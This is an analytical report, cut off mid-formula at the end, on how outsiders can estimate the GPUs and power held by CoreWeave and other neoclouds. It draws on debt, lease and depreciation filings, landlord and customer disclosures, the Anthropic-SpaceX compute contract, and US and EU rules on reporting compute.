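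An estimate of CoreWeave's hardware based only on its loans would miss some of the hardware behind prepaid contracts. CoreWeave said in November 2026 that customers had paid in advance on 70% of the year's deals, in some cases for the full value of the contract. Where the loan terms are public, lenders subtract payments already received when they value a contract. A contract with a large prepayment therefore supports a smaller loan, or none, for the same number of GPUs.

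CoreWeave's debt also leaves out most of its buildings, because it rents them and lists operating leases separately. In March 2026 it owed $10.1 billion on those leases, mainly for data centers. It had also signed leases that had not yet started, with estimated payments of $40.7 billion. That sum excludes one 525 MW site, where rent over 16 years would total between $18.7 billion and $19.6 billion. These commitments are better evidence of where CoreWeave plans to put future GPUs than its loans are, because it signs many of the leases years before the equipment arrives.

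The original size of a loan is a better guide to how much hardware CoreWeave has than the amount it still owes. Repayments cut the balance of DDTL 2.0 from $5.0 billion to $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but the GPUs bought with the loan could keep running. Adding up the original loan sizes, however, would count the same equipment twice if a new loan replaced an old one.

### Total debt and interest

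CoreWeave's debt grew from about $7.9 billion at the end of 2024 to $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and $24.9 billion in March 2026. By September 2026 it was about $46.9 billion, close to the $47 billion Gulf News reported.

DDTLs accounted for $11.8 billion, or 47%, of CoreWeave's debt in March 2026. The company owed another $5.0 billion to equipment makers and a software vendor, and $6.3 billion on senior and convertible notes, which gave investors no claim on a particular customer's contract. The remainder was mostly a revolving credit line, which works much like an overdraft.

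The share of debt linked to particular contracts probably fell over the next six months. CoreWeave raised more than $10 billion of unsecured and convertible debt in the second quarter (CoreWeave, 2026) and sold another $4.2 billion of convertible notes in the third. Together these equal almost two-thirds of the $22 billion increase in total debt. CoreWeave could spend the money on any customer's hardware, so outsiders can learn much less from this debt than from a DDTL of the same size.

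This may change in 2027. Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, said in November 2026 that the company would issue no more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 if yields stayed where they were. It plans to rely mainly on contract loans, customer prepayments, credit from suppliers and its own cash flow. More contract loans would give outsiders more detail about who gets the new hardware, but more prepayments would give them less, because CoreWeave reports prepayments as a total and need not name the customers.

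Net interest expense rose from $264 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $536 million a year later. It reached $640 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*) and $846 million in the third, and CoreWeave expects between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion in the fourth. Third-quarter interest was four times CoreWeave's operating income of $207 million, but interest fell as a share of revenue, from 27% in the first quarter of 2025 to 23% in the third quarter of 2026.

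CoreWeave also has to repay principal quickly, with 47% of the debt it had in March 2026 due by the end of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that between 43% and 62% of the principal due in 2027 is outside the contract loans, so no customer's payments are set aside to cover it. If CoreWeave could not pay those creditors, the GPUs behind a non-recourse loan would not necessarily stop running. That loan's lenders would want the customer's payments to continue and could look for another company to operate the GPUs, so ownership could change while the same customer kept using them.

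### How long GPUs keep their value

CoreWeave depreciates its equipment, which means it spreads the cost over the number of years management expects to use it. Figures in the 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026 imply an average of about six years. Property and equipment in service averaged about $28 billion at cost, and depreciation was $1.1 billion for the quarter, or about $4.5 billion a year.

Critics think six years is too long a depreciation period for GPUs. Gerut described investors' fears that GPUs lose their value quickly. Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, and each does more work for the same electricity, so a cloud company with limited power has a reason to replace old GPUs while they still work, or to rent them out cheaply. If that happens after three or four years, CoreWeave is recording too little expense now and will have to record a loss later, possibly while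 it still owes money on the equipment.

CoreWeave's technology equipment, mostly GPUs and the servers around them, averaged $23.8 billion at cost in the first quarter of 2026. Depreciating it over six years comes to about $990 million a quarter, and over four years to about $1.49 billion. The shorter life would have raised that quarter's operating loss from $144 million to about $640 million. It would also have turned the third quarter's operating profit into a loss, since CoreWeave had even more equipment by then.

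CoreWeave reported that rents for its older GPUs rose 30% to 50%, which favors its case because it suggests that customers are still willing to pay for old hardware. But the rise came during the 2026 shortage, when CoreWeave could sell everything it had, so it doesn't settle the critics' argument about what happens once newer GPUs are plentiful.

DDTL 5.5 offers better evidence because its lenders have money at stake. The loan will be repaid over about five years, while the contracts average three, so full repayment depends on customers renewing or on CoreWeave finding new ones. CoreWeave presented this as a sign of confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's GPUs. If the subsidiary repaid the loan evenly over five years, about $1 billion would still be outstanding when the average contract ended. The earlier loans are much weaker evidence because their lenders could expect full repayment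 from contracts already signed.

The lenders demanded a higher return for that risk. The Energy Mag reported that the banks first offered DDTL 5.5 at a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points and a price of 99 cents on the dollar, but later discussed 5.5 points and 97 cents. Three months earlier, DDTL 5.0 had the same ratings and a margin of 4.5 points. Part of the increase probably reflects growing concern about CoreWeave's debt in general, but doubts about the value of three-year-old GPUs would have the same effect. Even these lenders expect to be repaid before the six years are over.

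The dispute matters less for counting compute than for investors. A GPU that has lost most of its book value can still perform as many operations as when it was new. The original cost of CoreWeave's technology equipment, $26.6 billion in March 2026, is therefore a better starting point for estimating how much hardware it has than the depreciated value. If the critics are right, older GPUs will become cheap to rent, and developers who could not afford them before will be able to use them. These customers would probably fall below the 10% threshold for disclosure.

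## What other neoclouds, suppliers and customers report

CoreWeave's competitors, landlords and customers also publish accounts, some of which include facts that CoreWeave leaves out. One landlord reports where in North Dakota CoreWeave rents buildings, how much power they have and when they were ready. IREN, a smaller neocloud, names the customer behind its largest GPU loan. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed their shares in 2026, so readers can compare what each has told investors about the very large compute contract between them.

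### Nebius and IREN compared with CoreWeave

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, grew out of the Russian internet company Yandex. IREN is an Australian company that is turning its Bitcoin mines into GPU data centers. Both trade on the Nasdaq and are much smaller than CoreWeave. Nebius (2026) reported revenue of $981 million for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $228 million for IREN and $3.66 billion for CoreWeave.

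The figures below are for September 2026 unless the table gives another date. A dash means the company gave no figure in its results highlights.

| Item | CoreWeave | Nebius | IREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named customers | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others | Microsoft, Meta, Databricks, Snowflake and others | Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Perplexity and others |
| Microsoft contract | – | about $17 billion (2025) | $9.7 billion |
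| Meta contracts | up to $14.2 billion and about $21 billion | about $3 billion (2025) and up to $27 billion (March 2026) | – |
| Contracted revenue | $132.5 billion (backlog) | $38.7 billion (RPO) | $20.3 billion (backlog) |
| GPUs | more than 250,000 (December 2024) | – | 140,000 (target for end of 2026) |
| Power in use | more than 1.7 GW | – | about 0.3 GW (target for end of 2026) |
| Power secured | more than 4.6 GW | 4 GW | about 5 GW (May 2026) |
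| Debt | about $46.9 billion | $5.75 billion raised in the quarter | $6.4 billion of GPU loans arranged |

The debt figures are the least comparable. ABC Money's *Nebius Q3 2026 earnings beat forecasts, shares still fall 9%* (2026) gives the amount Nebius borrowed in one quarter, which is only part of what it owes. IREN's total covers its GPU loans but not its convertible notes.

Techzine's *Nebius hits 355 percent growth and signs AI deal with Meta* is the source for Nebius's two 2025 contracts. It gives the value of the Microsoft contract as at least 17 billion euros, though the currency should apparently be dollars. In March 2026 Nebius announced another agreement with Meta, worth $12 billion for dedicated capacity and up to $15 billion more for additional capacity. Without the additional capacity, the three contracts are worth about $32 billion, which is more than four-fifths of Nebius's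 RPO before subtracting the revenue it has already earned from them.

Nebius's RPO grew by only $1.2 billion during the quarter, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026), although customers had committed more than $12 billion since the quarter began. Nebius's revenue for the quarter was less than $1 billion, so new contracts can have added only about $2.2 billion to RPO by the end of September. Customers probably signed most of the rest in October and November, or the contracts include amounts that do not yet count as RPO.

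Nebius's revenue is also a poor guide to how many GPUs it owns. In the third quarter, $325 million, about a third of its revenue, came from what Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026) calls an asset-light model. Partners pay for the computing capacity, and Nebius supplies the design and cloud platform. Dividing all of Nebius's revenue by its own megawatts would therefore overstate what its hardware earns per megawatt.

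IREN gives an unusually full account of its Microsoft contract. In August, IREN (2026) reported that it had delivered Horizon 1, the first of four blocks at Childress, Texas, each with 50 MW of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone). In February, IREN (2026) had said that a $3.6 billion loan and a $1.9 billion prepayment from Microsoft would cover 95% of the GPU-related spending. That implies spending of about $5.8 billion, or $29 million per megawatt of IT power across the four blocks. CoreWeave's loans give only a rough range for the same ratio.

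IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of IREN's backlog, or $13.5 billion, comes from investment-grade customers. The Microsoft contract and a $3.4 billion contract with Nvidia total $13.1 billion, nearly all of that amount. The remaining $7 billion or so of the backlog comes from other customers, including a "leading frontier AI lab" that IREN does not name. The lab's contract is therefore worth at most about $7 billion, unless the lab has an investment-grade rating.

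In May, IREN (2026) described its 2026 expansion as 480 MW, but in August it gave about 0.3 GW of IT power for what appears to be the same expansion. Comparing the 480 MW figure with another company's IT power would overstate IREN's capacity by about 60%. Dividing 0.3 GW by the 140,000 GPUs gives 2.1 kW per GPU, which is within the range estimated earlier for Blackwell hardware.

IREN's revenue target revealed a delay, much as CoreWeave's did in 2025. In November 2026 IREN postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue from the end of the year to January 2027. wallstreet-online's *IREN verliert 17 Prozent* (2026) attributes this to network changes that Microsoft requested and to late suppliers. Nebius also moved some capacity from 2026 to the first half of 2027, according to Infobae's *Nebius eleva un 12% el beneficio hasta septiembre y dispara su previsión* (2026). ServerNews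 adds that the delayed capacity includes later phases of a New Jersey project and that the related customer contracts remain in force.

### Lighter rules for foreign companies

A company incorporated outside the United States, such as Nebius or IREN, may qualify as a "foreign private issuer" and report less often. It loses that status if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares and it meets any one of three conditions: most of its assets are in the United States, it is run mainly from there, or most of its directors or executives are US citizens or residents. A neocloud with majority US ownership can therefore lose the status as it grows if it builds most of its data centers in the United States.

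A foreign private issuer has four months after its financial year ends to file an annual report on Form 20-F, while the largest US companies have 60 days to file a 10-K. Instead of 10-Qs and 8-Ks, the foreign issuer files Form 6-K to report important information that it publishes under its home country's law, files with its stock exchange or sends to shareholders. Regulation FD does not apply to it.

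For tracking compute, the most important difference is that foreign private issuers don't have to file 8-Ks. CoreWeave had four business days to report its September 2025 agreement with OpenAI, but no US rule gives foreign private issuers a list of events to report or a fixed number of days to report them. They don't have to file 10-Qs either, so their notes on major customers and RPO may appear only once a year. Investors usually expect more than the minimum, and in November 2026 Nebius published quarterly results, including its RPO, two days after CoreWeave did. A company's forms show which rules it follows, and a foreign company that files 10-Ks and 10-Qs is reporting as a US company would.

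### What landlords reveal about CoreWeave's sites

Some of CoreWeave's landlords publish the power capacity of individual sites, because a lease with CoreWeave is a large part of their business. Applied Digital, which builds data centers and leases them to cloud companies, told investors on a call in 2025 that CoreWeave had signed leases of about 15 years for 250 MW at Ellendale, North Dakota. Applied Digital (2025) expected about $7 billion in revenue from the leases and planned to open a 100 MW building in the fourth quarter of 2025 and a 150 MW building in mid-2026.

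In July 2026, Applied Digital (2026) said that the first 75 MW of the second building was ready for service, which brought the campus to 175 MW. Half of the second building was therefore ready by about mid-2026. "Ready for service" describes the building, so that is the earliest CoreWeave could have run GPUs there.

Applied Digital's filings also help connect these buildings with one of CoreWeave's loans. In its results for the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, Applied Digital said it had moved the two leases to a CoreWeave subsidiary as part of a refinancing that received an A3 rating. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, DDTL 4.0, has the same rating and also went to a subsidiary. The loan would pay for equipment needing an estimated 224 to 320 MW, and the two buildings have 250 MW. The buildings therefore probably hold much of the hardware financed by DDTL 4.0. If press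 reports about that loan are right, the GPUs at Ellendale serve Meta. Applied Digital names neither the loan nor the final customer in that passage, so the connection depends on the match in rating, timing and size.

Core Scientific, the landlord linked to CoreWeave's 2025 delay, reported with its fourth-quarter 2025 results that it had energized about 350 MW for CoreWeave and expected to deliver the full 590 MW by early 2027. Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity, Sees 200 MW Billing*, an automated summary that needs checking against the filing, gives 262 MW for Denton, Texas; 70 MW for Muskogee, Oklahoma; and 65 MW for Marble, North Carolina. It also reports that CoreWeave was paying for only about 200 MW at the time.

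CoreWeave had more than 850 MW of active power at the end of 2025. If the companies measure power in the same way, its landlord Core Scientific supplied about 41% of that power by the energized figure of 350 MW, or about 24% by the billed figure of 200 MW. Both shares are above the roughly 20% of contracted power that CoreWeave told investors was the most any one provider supplied.

Landlords can also withhold their tenants' names. In 2026, Applied Digital announced three leases with the same "high investment-grade hyperscaler", two of them worth about $7.5 billion each. It did not name the tenant, though the sites are public.

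### What the largest customers and Nvidia disclose

Microsoft, Meta and Oracle file the same forms as CoreWeave. Accounting rules require them to disclose major leases they have signed but that have not yet started, and certain long-term purchases they cannot cancel. They usually report totals without naming suppliers. A contract with a neocloud can count as a lease if the customer controls particular machines for the whole term, but it is a purchase of services if the supplier may use any suitable machine.

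The neoclouds' announcements provide some of the missing breakdown. CoreWeave and Nebius have announced contracts with Meta worth up to about $65 billion in total, and Nebius and IREN have announced about $27 billion in contracts with Microsoft. Microsoft's total commitments to neoclouds must be higher than that, since it is also one of CoreWeave's largest customers.

Microsoft and Oracle sell compute as well as buying it, so their RPO includes commitments from AI laboratories, but no accounting rule requires them to break it down by customer. For Microsoft, its customers' accounts provide some of the missing information. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. Microsoft probably paid CoreWeave about $3.4 billion that year. Even if all the capacity it bought served OpenAI, that payment would be only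 about a fifth of what OpenAI paid Microsoft, so most of the compute OpenAI got through Microsoft probably came from elsewhere.

Anthropic's draft prospectus gives a more detailed list. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September 2026, gives these amounts:

| Supplier | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | – |
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
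| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | through 2029 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| AMD | more than $20 billion | – |

The six amounts add up to the $518 billion in the headline. Anthropic said that about 80% of the total is non-cancelable or due regardless of use, and the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts together make up that share. Because the six amounts account for the whole total, it includes nothing for CoreWeave, which signed an agreement with Anthropic in 2026. Public figures for a customer's largest commitments can therefore omit a smaller supplier's contract.

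Nvidia appears in these filings as supplier, investor and customer. Its accounts do not link its largest customers to particular clusters, and some of its direct customers assemble servers for others. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and reports its holdings in US-listed companies every quarter on Form 13F. It also owns 9.3% of Nebius, according to Infobae. IREN has given Nvidia the right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each.

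Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through April 2032. It also has a five-year, $3.4 billion contract to rent Nvidia-made Blackwell GPUs from IREN. IREN will install them in existing buildings at Childress, using 60 MW of capacity, and expects service to build up from early 2027. The contract averages about $11 million per megawatt per year.

### Following one contract through two companies' filings

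A reader can match a contract by comparing the parties, dates, value and capacity that each side reports. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is a good test because both companies published a prospectus in 2026. SpaceX now owns xAI, which built the Colossus data centers in Memphis.

The supplier, SpaceX, gave the first account of its deal with Anthropic in the S-1 it filed on 20 May 2026. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, with lower payments in May and June 2026. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of nearly $45 billion over the full term. The 35 months at full price come to $43.75 billion, which leaves about $1 billion for the two cheaper months. In a revised S-1, quoted in the robonomics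 newsletter's *SpaceX*, the company put the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs.

Anthropic's account comes from two versions of its prospectus. CNA covered the confidential draft, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) covered the public October version.

| Item | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | SpaceX | xAI in the draft, SpaceX in the public version |
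| Date of agreements | May 2026 | May to October 2026 |
| End | May 2029 | 2029 |
| Termination | 90 days' notice by either side | mostly cancelable on 90 days' notice |
| Value | about $45 billion | up to $84.5 billion, later up to $120.5 billion |
| Hardware | about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia GPUs |

The dates, notice period and hardware type match, but the values differ, probably because Anthropic combined the May agreements with later ones. If the original contract is still worth about $45 billion, the additions came to about $40 billion in the draft and $75 billion in the public version. Anthropic's total does not show how much of the increase is for new GPUs, how much is for optional capacity, or whether the price changed.

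Anthropic, the customer, also gives too little detail to confirm SpaceX's GPU count. The company does not break down its capacity by chip type or state it in gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Neocloud prices provide a partial check on SpaceX's numbers. An annual payment of $15 billion for 325,000 GPUs is about $5.27 per GPU-hour, well above the $1.39 to $2.07 implied by CoreWeave's total revenue. The GPU count could be too low, which would inflate the hourly price, but prices for new contracts had also risen sharply. At 1.4 to 2.4 kW per GPU, Anthropic would be paying $19 million to $33 million a year per megawatt. IREN reported more than $20 million per megawatt of IT power for recent three-year contracts, and Nebius reported more than $25 million for its third-quarter deals. SpaceX's numbers are therefore plausible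 for 2026, though the notice period may also have raised the price.

The notice period can make the same contract look very different in the two companies' accounts. Under US accounting rules, a contract that the customer can end without a substantial penalty generally counts toward RPO only for the period in which the customer is committed. If Anthropic owes no such penalty, SpaceX's RPO would include about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion. That is less than a tenth of the contract's full value, so a reader who looked only at RPO could miss most of it.

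### Counting the same compute more than once

CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN have a combined $191.5 billion in contracted revenue. This sum mixes RPO with backlog, but it involves little double counting as long as the three companies rent out different GPUs. Double counting becomes a problem when a reader adds figures from companies at different points in the same supply chain.

For example, Applied Digital expects $7 billion in rent from CoreWeave over about 15 years for the 250 MW at Ellendale. At CoreWeave's average revenue of $9.2 million per megawatt, the same buildings would bring CoreWeave $2.3 billion a year, or $11.5 billion under a five-year contract. CoreWeave would include that amount in its backlog, and its customer would have a commitment of the same size. The three figures add up to $30 billion, although the customer pays only $11.5 billion and CoreWeave pays the rent out of it.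 If the customer were a cloud company that had sold the capacity to a laboratory, the cloud company's backlog and the laboratory's commitment would add two more figures.

Adding up different companies' figures double-counts a larger share of megawatts and GPUs than of dollars. Applied Digital's rent comes to about $1.9 million a year per megawatt, a fifth of CoreWeave's revenue per megawatt, because it covers the building but not the GPUs. But both companies report the same megawatts, so adding their power figures counts all of that capacity twice.

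Lambda, a private American neocloud, has a similar chain. Its backlog rose from $15 billion in June 2026 to $50 billion in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia-Backed Cloud Computing Firm Lambda Looks To Raise $4B In Final Round*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report on a letter to investors. The increase equals the value of Lambda's $35 billion contract with Anthropic, which Lambda will serve from a Texas site that another company, Hut 8, operates. Hut 8's lease, Lambda's backlog and Anthropic's commitments could therefore all include money for the same GPUs.

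A reader can avoid most double counting by using figures from one type of company for each question. Owners' figures are best for counting hardware, and final users' figures for showing which laboratory has the compute. Landlords' filings help locate the hardware but do not add to the total. This method fails when a company such as Microsoft rents capacity and does not report whether it uses or resells it. Nebius's asset-light deals create a risk of undercounting, because a count of Nebius's own GPUs would miss hardware its partners own.

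### Which large holders remain private

Two of the largest private holders and users of frontier compute went public in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. OpenAI and Lambda had not gone public.

| Company | Status in November 2026 | Main public evidence on compute |
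|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI | listed in June | Anthropic contract and its number of GPUs |
| Anthropic | listed on 19 November | compute spending and future commitments |
| OpenAI | confidential filing, listing postponed to 2027 | leaked accounts for 2025, suppliers' filings |
| Lambda | private, aims to list in 2027 | press reports on a letter to investors |

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its filing. It recorded $2.38 billion of that as the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware, which estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Accounting rules separate the cost of sales from research spending, so a laboratory's accounts show this division, which no neocloud's accounts provide. Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource and does not explain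 how it divides the cost, and readers can't work out the size of any one training run.

Anthropic's total commitments are harder to determine. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) noted that the public S-1 of 26 October left out one aggregate amount. Press estimates ranged from $542 billion to $807 billion, with some counting only firm commitments and others including optional spending. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites $895.4 billion from the amended S-1 of 2 November. Only $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months, so most of the total is little evidence of how much compute Anthropic has now.

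OpenAI remains the most important gap. It has filed confidentially for an IPO but has put off the listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. They are useful for its total costs, but OpenAI did not publish them for investors and has no duty to update them. Its suppliers file more regularly, but their filings cover only the contracts they choose or have to disclose.

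Lambda had no public S-1 as of October 2026, according to a search of the SEC's database reported in SmartAsset's *Lambda IPO* (2026). Other large holders of compute, such as ByteDance in China and the American neocloud Crusoe, were also private at the start of 2026. Outsiders depend on what these companies' listed customers, landlords and chip suppliers report, and a contract between two private companies may not appear in any filing.

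## Rules that would make companies report compute directly

The United States appears to have no rule in force that makes companies report how much frontier compute they own, rent out or use. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent AI developers a mandatory survey, and that September it proposed requiring quarterly reports on large training runs and computing clusters. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind both. The European Union makes developers record how much compute they used in training, but the figures go to officials, not the public, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave do not have to supply them.

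| Measure | Who reports | Threshold | How often | Who sees the data | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US quarterly reporting rule | Developers and holders of clusters | 10<sup>26</sup> operations per training run, or 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second per cluster | Quarterly | Commerce Department | Proposed in 2024, order behind it revoked |
| US customer identification rule | Cloud providers, about foreign customers | 10<sup>26</sup> operations (interim test) | Within 15 days of a transaction | Commerce Department | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finalized |
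| EU AI Act | Developers | 10<sup>25</sup> operations for notification | Within two weeks | European Commission | In force |
| EU data center scheme | Data center operators | 500 kW of computing equipment | Yearly | Officials, with totals for the public | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No compute figure required | – | In force |
| H.R. 9183 | AI data center operators | 50 MW | Yearly | Environmental Protection Agency and the public | Introduced in June 2026 |

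### The 2023 order and the proposed quarterly reports

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the finished model and share the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

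The order set interim reporting thresholds until Commerce could write its own. The reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. They also covered any computing cluster whose machines were in a single data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

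The US Commerce Department sent its survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop advanced AI models, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The US government has collected this kind of information directly at least once. CoreWeave may not have received the survey, because it rents out hardware and is not known for developing large models.

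The same document contains the rule Commerce proposed in September 2024 to replace the one-time survey. A company would have had to email the department by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any above-threshold training runs or new clusters it planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. A company that had reported once could have stopped only after confirming for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to declare.

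Commerce kept the threshold for training runs but changed the definition of a cluster. It dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center, so a group of linked buildings could count as a single cluster. It also raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower systems.

The proposed rule is less specific about hardware than the order. It lists the topics Commerce's questions had to cover, which were training activities, control of the finished model, safety tests and other risks, but the list does not mention a cluster's location or computing power. The list was only a minimum, so Commerce could have asked for both, and the order required it to collect them. But a company could not have told from the proposed rule exactly which hardware figures it would have to report.

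Renting would have split the information between two reports. If OpenAI had trained a model on a CoreWeave cluster, CoreWeave, as the owner, would have reported the cluster, and OpenAI would have reported the training run. The proposal didn't require either company to name the other, so officials would have had to ask for that information.

The public would not have seen the companies' answers. The Defense Production Act, which gives the Commerce Department its power to survey industry, prohibits officials from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. Because the survey power comes from the act and not the 2023 order, a later administration could revive the rule without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

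### How large a cluster or training run has to be

Neither the order nor the proposed rule specifies a number format for measuring a cluster's speed. GPUs run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the choice of format changes the minimum size of a reportable cluster by about a factor of two. The power figures below assume 1.4 kW per H100 and 2.4 kW per Blackwell GPU.

| GPU | Number format | GPUs needed for 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Approximate power |
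|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| H100 | 8-bit | 50,000 | 70 MW |
| Blackwell | 16-bit | 40,000 | 96 MW |
| Blackwell | 8-bit | 20,000 | 48 MW |

CoreWeave's average data center at the end of 2024 had less than a sixth of the speed needed to require a report, even if all its GPUs were H100s and Commerce used the 8-bit figure. CoreWeave would have had to report only its largest clusters, if any, and could have left out most of its 250,000 GPUs. But a newer 100 MW building, such as the first one CoreWeave leased in Ellendale, North Dakota, would hold about 42,000 Blackwell GPUs if filled with them. Those GPUs would pass the threshold in either format if they shared one network.

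The threshold for training runs is easier to apply because it counts total operations, regardless of how many GPUs perform them. Reaching it with H100s would take about 32,000 of them running for 90 days, which would cost about $140 million to rent at $2 per GPU-hour. The Commerce Department estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

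### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

In January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, had proposed a separate rule for cloud companies. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any deal with them that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model usable for cyberattacks. The bureau would have defined such models in later guidance. The 2023 order's interim test was 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster large enough to be reportable.

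A provider would have had 15 days to file each report, which had to include:

- the customer's name, address and ultimate owner
- how the customer paid, and the internet addresses it used to manage the account
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and end dates
- the model of the main AI chip
- how the customer protected the finished model, and any serious security breaches in the past four years.

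This is the only US proposal described here that would have put the customer, the hardware and the training run in one report, but it covered only foreign customers. CoreWeave would have had to report a large enough training run by Cohere, a Canadian developer that also rents from it, but not a model that OpenAI or Meta trained for itself.

Because of the words "could result," providers might also have reported GPUs that never trained anything. A foreign customer that rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days has enough compute to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even if it uses all of them to answer users' questions. A provider that didn't know the customer's plans would have been safer reporting the deal, because civil fines could reach twice the value of the transaction and willful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

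Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to report to their US supplier, which would have passed the information to Commerce. In one of the bureau's examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment in another company's building. The company doing the training has to file the report, so a landlord such as Core Scientific would probably not have had to report what ran in its buildings.

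Providers with a good enough program for preventing abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes the institute's work on how the industry could run abuse-prevention programs jointly.

The proposal's identity checks go back to the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. Biden's order added the training reports and the requirement that foreign resellers also verify their customers' identities. In March 2025, the AI policy database AGORA still listed the whole rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*.

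### US policy after the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. His own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that it creates a category of "covered frontier models" but does not require developers to get a license or approval. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, describe a process in which developers can work with the government on the security of their models.

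Export controls could have supplied some of the missing data. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which set conditions for selling AI chips abroad, including reporting requirements. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that, two days before some of those conditions were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. Freifeld (2026) reported the withdrawal of a later chip export plan in March 2026, which a former official attributed to differing views within the administration.

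Commerce does not treat cloud services as exports, even when a foreign customer rents chips over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let the department regulate such access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins noted after the vote that the bill still needed action by the Senate Banking Committee. The bill would let Commerce require licenses, and the applications would give officials some information about foreign customers and the hardware they wanted, but none about American customers.

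### What the European Union collects

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the clearest example of an existing compute reporting rule. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose AI model in the EU have had to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used in training (such as the number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy use. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Some open-source models are exempt.

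The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations could create "systemic risk", and the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, or about the number of operations 3,200 H100s would perform in 90 days. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but it does not have to publish their compute, and officials must protect trade secrets.

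The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how developers can estimate training compute from their hardware:

operations = number of chips × training time × maximum speed per chip × share of that speed achieved

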